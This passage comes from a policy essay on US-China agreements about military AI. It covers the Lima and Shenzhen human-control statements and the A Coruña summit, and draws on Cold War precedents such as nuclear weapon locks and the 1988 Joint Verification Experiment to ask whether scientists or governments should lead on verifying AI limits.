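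At the summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit text. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want limits on military AI but fear accepting them if their rivals do not. The United States did not sign, though it had endorsed the texts of both earlier summits.

The published Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the presidents also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control, but the statement contains no such commitment. Either military can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide may depend heavily on both.

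The wording of the Shenzhen understanding is even less certain, because most of what is public comes from a television interview. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent is quoted as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The second version would allow an officer to launch a swarm of drones and let them choose every target, while the first would require a person to take part in each choice. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

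The near miss with the cargo ship shows the limits of either version. People were involved throughout, but they ordered the boarding because they believed the chatbot's output. Requiring a person in the decision helps little if that person cannot tell when the system is wrong. Militaries therefore need research on how often such systems invent facts and how to detect this, and much of that research comes from civilian laboratories.

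### Two Cold War precedents

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization, but the two countries did no research together. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the exchange was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidents and because early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The United States also had no need to check whether the Soviets used the design, because a country that fears losing control of its own weapons will want good locks anyway.

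Later locks on nuclear weapons were more closely tied to the weapon's design. In the 1990s the Clinton administration reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with them. The nearest AI equivalent to the earlier locks is a safety method that someone can describe in a paper, such as a way to stop an agent from copying itself. A laboratory can share such a method with a rival by publishing it, if funding terms and secrecy rules allow. A method that works only with detailed knowledge of one company's model would be more like the later locks.

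The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 involved much closer contact. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it. American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit and distrusted yield estimates based on distant seismic waves, which depend on the rock at the test site. They preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it.

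In August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. They compared readings from cables buried near the explosions with seismic measurements of the same blasts. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty finally came into force that December.

The governments had agreed on the norm 14 years before the experiment, so joint research did not create it. Both said from 1976 that they would respect the limit, and the research helped turn a promise that one side doubted into a treaty that both could check.

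Private scientists prepared the way for official US monitoring of Soviet nuclear tests. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That summer American seismologists set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, two years before the US government sent anyone there. This was evidence that the Soviets would accept foreign monitors, though probably more because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a test ban than because the seismologists persuaded them.

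### Do scientists have to go first?

Those who think scientists should lead can cite Kazakhstan. Scientists can try out an idea before any official has to defend it, and they may keep talking when governments stop, as they did between the Geneva talks of 2024 and the New York talks of 2026. They also understand the technical meaning of an agreement's terms. A requirement that AI remain "under human control" could mean an off switch, a person who approves each action, or a model that follows instructions reliably, and engineers build each of these differently. Kelly and colleagues argue similarly that officials need to be in the habit of talking before the first crisis.

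The main evidence for governments acting alone is the Lima statement. Biden and Xi agreed to it after a single round of official AI talks, and no joint American-Chinese team had studied AI in nuclear command. The scientists' red lines of March 2024 did not cover nuclear launch decisions, so they are an unlikely source for the statement. Former officials such as Henry Kissinger, who discussed AI risks with Xi in Beijing in 2023, may have had more influence.

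American and Chinese officials also seem to have reached much common ground on AI risks without doing research together. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents on AI, from official policies to company papers, in the original languages. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. Both countries want AI systems to be reliable, for instance, and want users to know more about how the systems work. The comparison is limited because the researchers settled disagreements about grading the overlap through discussion, without formally testing consistency, and collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump revoked the Biden order that supplied much of the American material. Agreement on paper also doesn't prove that anyone follows it.

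How rival states cooperate on AI safety probably depends on whether either would be tempted to cheat. Neither president wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so each has reason to keep the Lima promise even if the other breaks it. Each side likewise had reason to put locks on its nuclear weapons whether or not the other did. A limit on training compute or autonomous weapons is more like the nuclear test ban, because a country that secretly broke it could gain an advantage. Governments can announce such a limit without scientists, but they will have trouble trusting it until experts from both sides have worked out how to check compliance.

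Autonomous weapons will be especially hard to check. Seismologists can detect an underground explosion from another continent, but a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Any inspection method would probably require each military to reveal something about its software. Some of the Americans and Chinese best placed to invent a less intrusive method are robustness researchers at universities such as Shanghai Jiao Tong, but the Pentagon no longer funds joint research with those universities.
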